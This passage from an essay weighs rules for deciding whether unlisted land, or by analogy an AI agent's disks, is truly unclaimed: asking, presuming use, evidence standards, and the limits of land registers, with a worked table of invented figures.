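The simplest remedy is to add an "unknown" category, so that an unlisted parcel no longer counts as free. This is more accurate, but someone still has to decide what to do with unknown land. If a ministry leases it out as before, the new label has no effect. If everyone leaves it alone, all 56 holders in the invented district are safe, but the 20 free parcels go unused.

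Another remedy is to ask before taking, but the result depends on how many holders hear the question. If half of the 56 holders come forward, 48 parcels remain, and 28 of those still have holders. Silence after a notice in a distant newspaper is therefore poor evidence that land has no holder. People may be away with their herds, unable to read the notice, or afraid to answer it.

A third possibility is to presume that anything showing signs of use has a holder, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Suppose surveyors see signs of use on 42 of the 56 held parcels and, by mistake, on 2 of the 20 free ones. They leave those 44 parcels alone. Of the other 32, 14 have holders. If the surveyors then ask about the 32 and half of those 14 holders answer, 25 parcels remain with no known holder.

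| Rule for the 76 unlisted parcels | Treated as free | Of these, held by someone |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every unlisted parcel as free | 76 | 56 (74%) |
| Ask, and half of the holders answer | 48 | 28 (58%) |
| Presume that land in visible use has a holder | 32 | 14 (44%) |
| Presume this, then ask about the rest | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Leave all unlisted land alone | 0 | 0 |

Presuming and asking work better together than separately, but seven families still lose their land. They are likely to be the ones whose use is hardest to see and who are hardest to reach, such as herders who visit once a year. It would therefore make sense to look for them in person before doing anything permanent to the land. For the disks, the agent could switch off access for a year before deleting anything, and the scientist would notice when she came to write her report.

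### Costs, false claims and honest buyers

All of this takes time and money, but developers do not have to investigate everything. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that somebody holds the thing, multiplied by what that person would lose, exceeds the cost of asking. Assuming that a question always reaches the holder, a 74 per cent chance justifies asking when the loss is more than about 1.4 times the cost, and a 17 per cent chance justifies it when the loss is more than about six times the cost. The loss of a burial ground or ten years of research data would easily exceed either threshold, but the loss of a temporary file that a program can recreate would not.

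The people who save money by not asking about unrecorded claims usually don't bear the loss. An investor who counts only his own costs will ask too rarely, so a law or the company deploying the agent may have to require him to ask.

A presumption in favour of holders could also attract false claims. Some people would put up huts on empty land when they heard that an investor was coming, and some employees would label disks they had forgotten about years ago. Claimants should therefore have to offer some evidence, but of a kind that real holders can produce. Requiring a deed would exclude honest claimants as well as dishonest ones. Neighbours can instead testify about who grazes a pasture, and graves and wells are hard to fake quickly.

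Rival claims are more common than invented ones and can be expensive, as Richard Bradley found when he bought Lemane. But a system can avoid the worst mistake, treating claimed land as free, without settling such a dispute. If two villages both claim a pasture, an investor can be fairly sure it is not free, even if he does not know which village is right.

The most serious objection is that people depend on registers, and a rule that let any unwritten claim defeat a registered title would bring back the lawsuits that Torrens set out to end. But the law can strongly protect buyers who rely on a registered owner's entry while giving very little protection to people who take a parcel because it has no entry. Most buyers would notice no difference, since they usually buy from a registered owner.

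That distinction does not help where an official has registered a grant over land that other people already held. The register then contains an entry, and the buyer has relied on it in good faith, as the owners in Richmond did. Better inference by the buyer or the buyer's software would come too late, because the government had already made the mistake when it granted the land.
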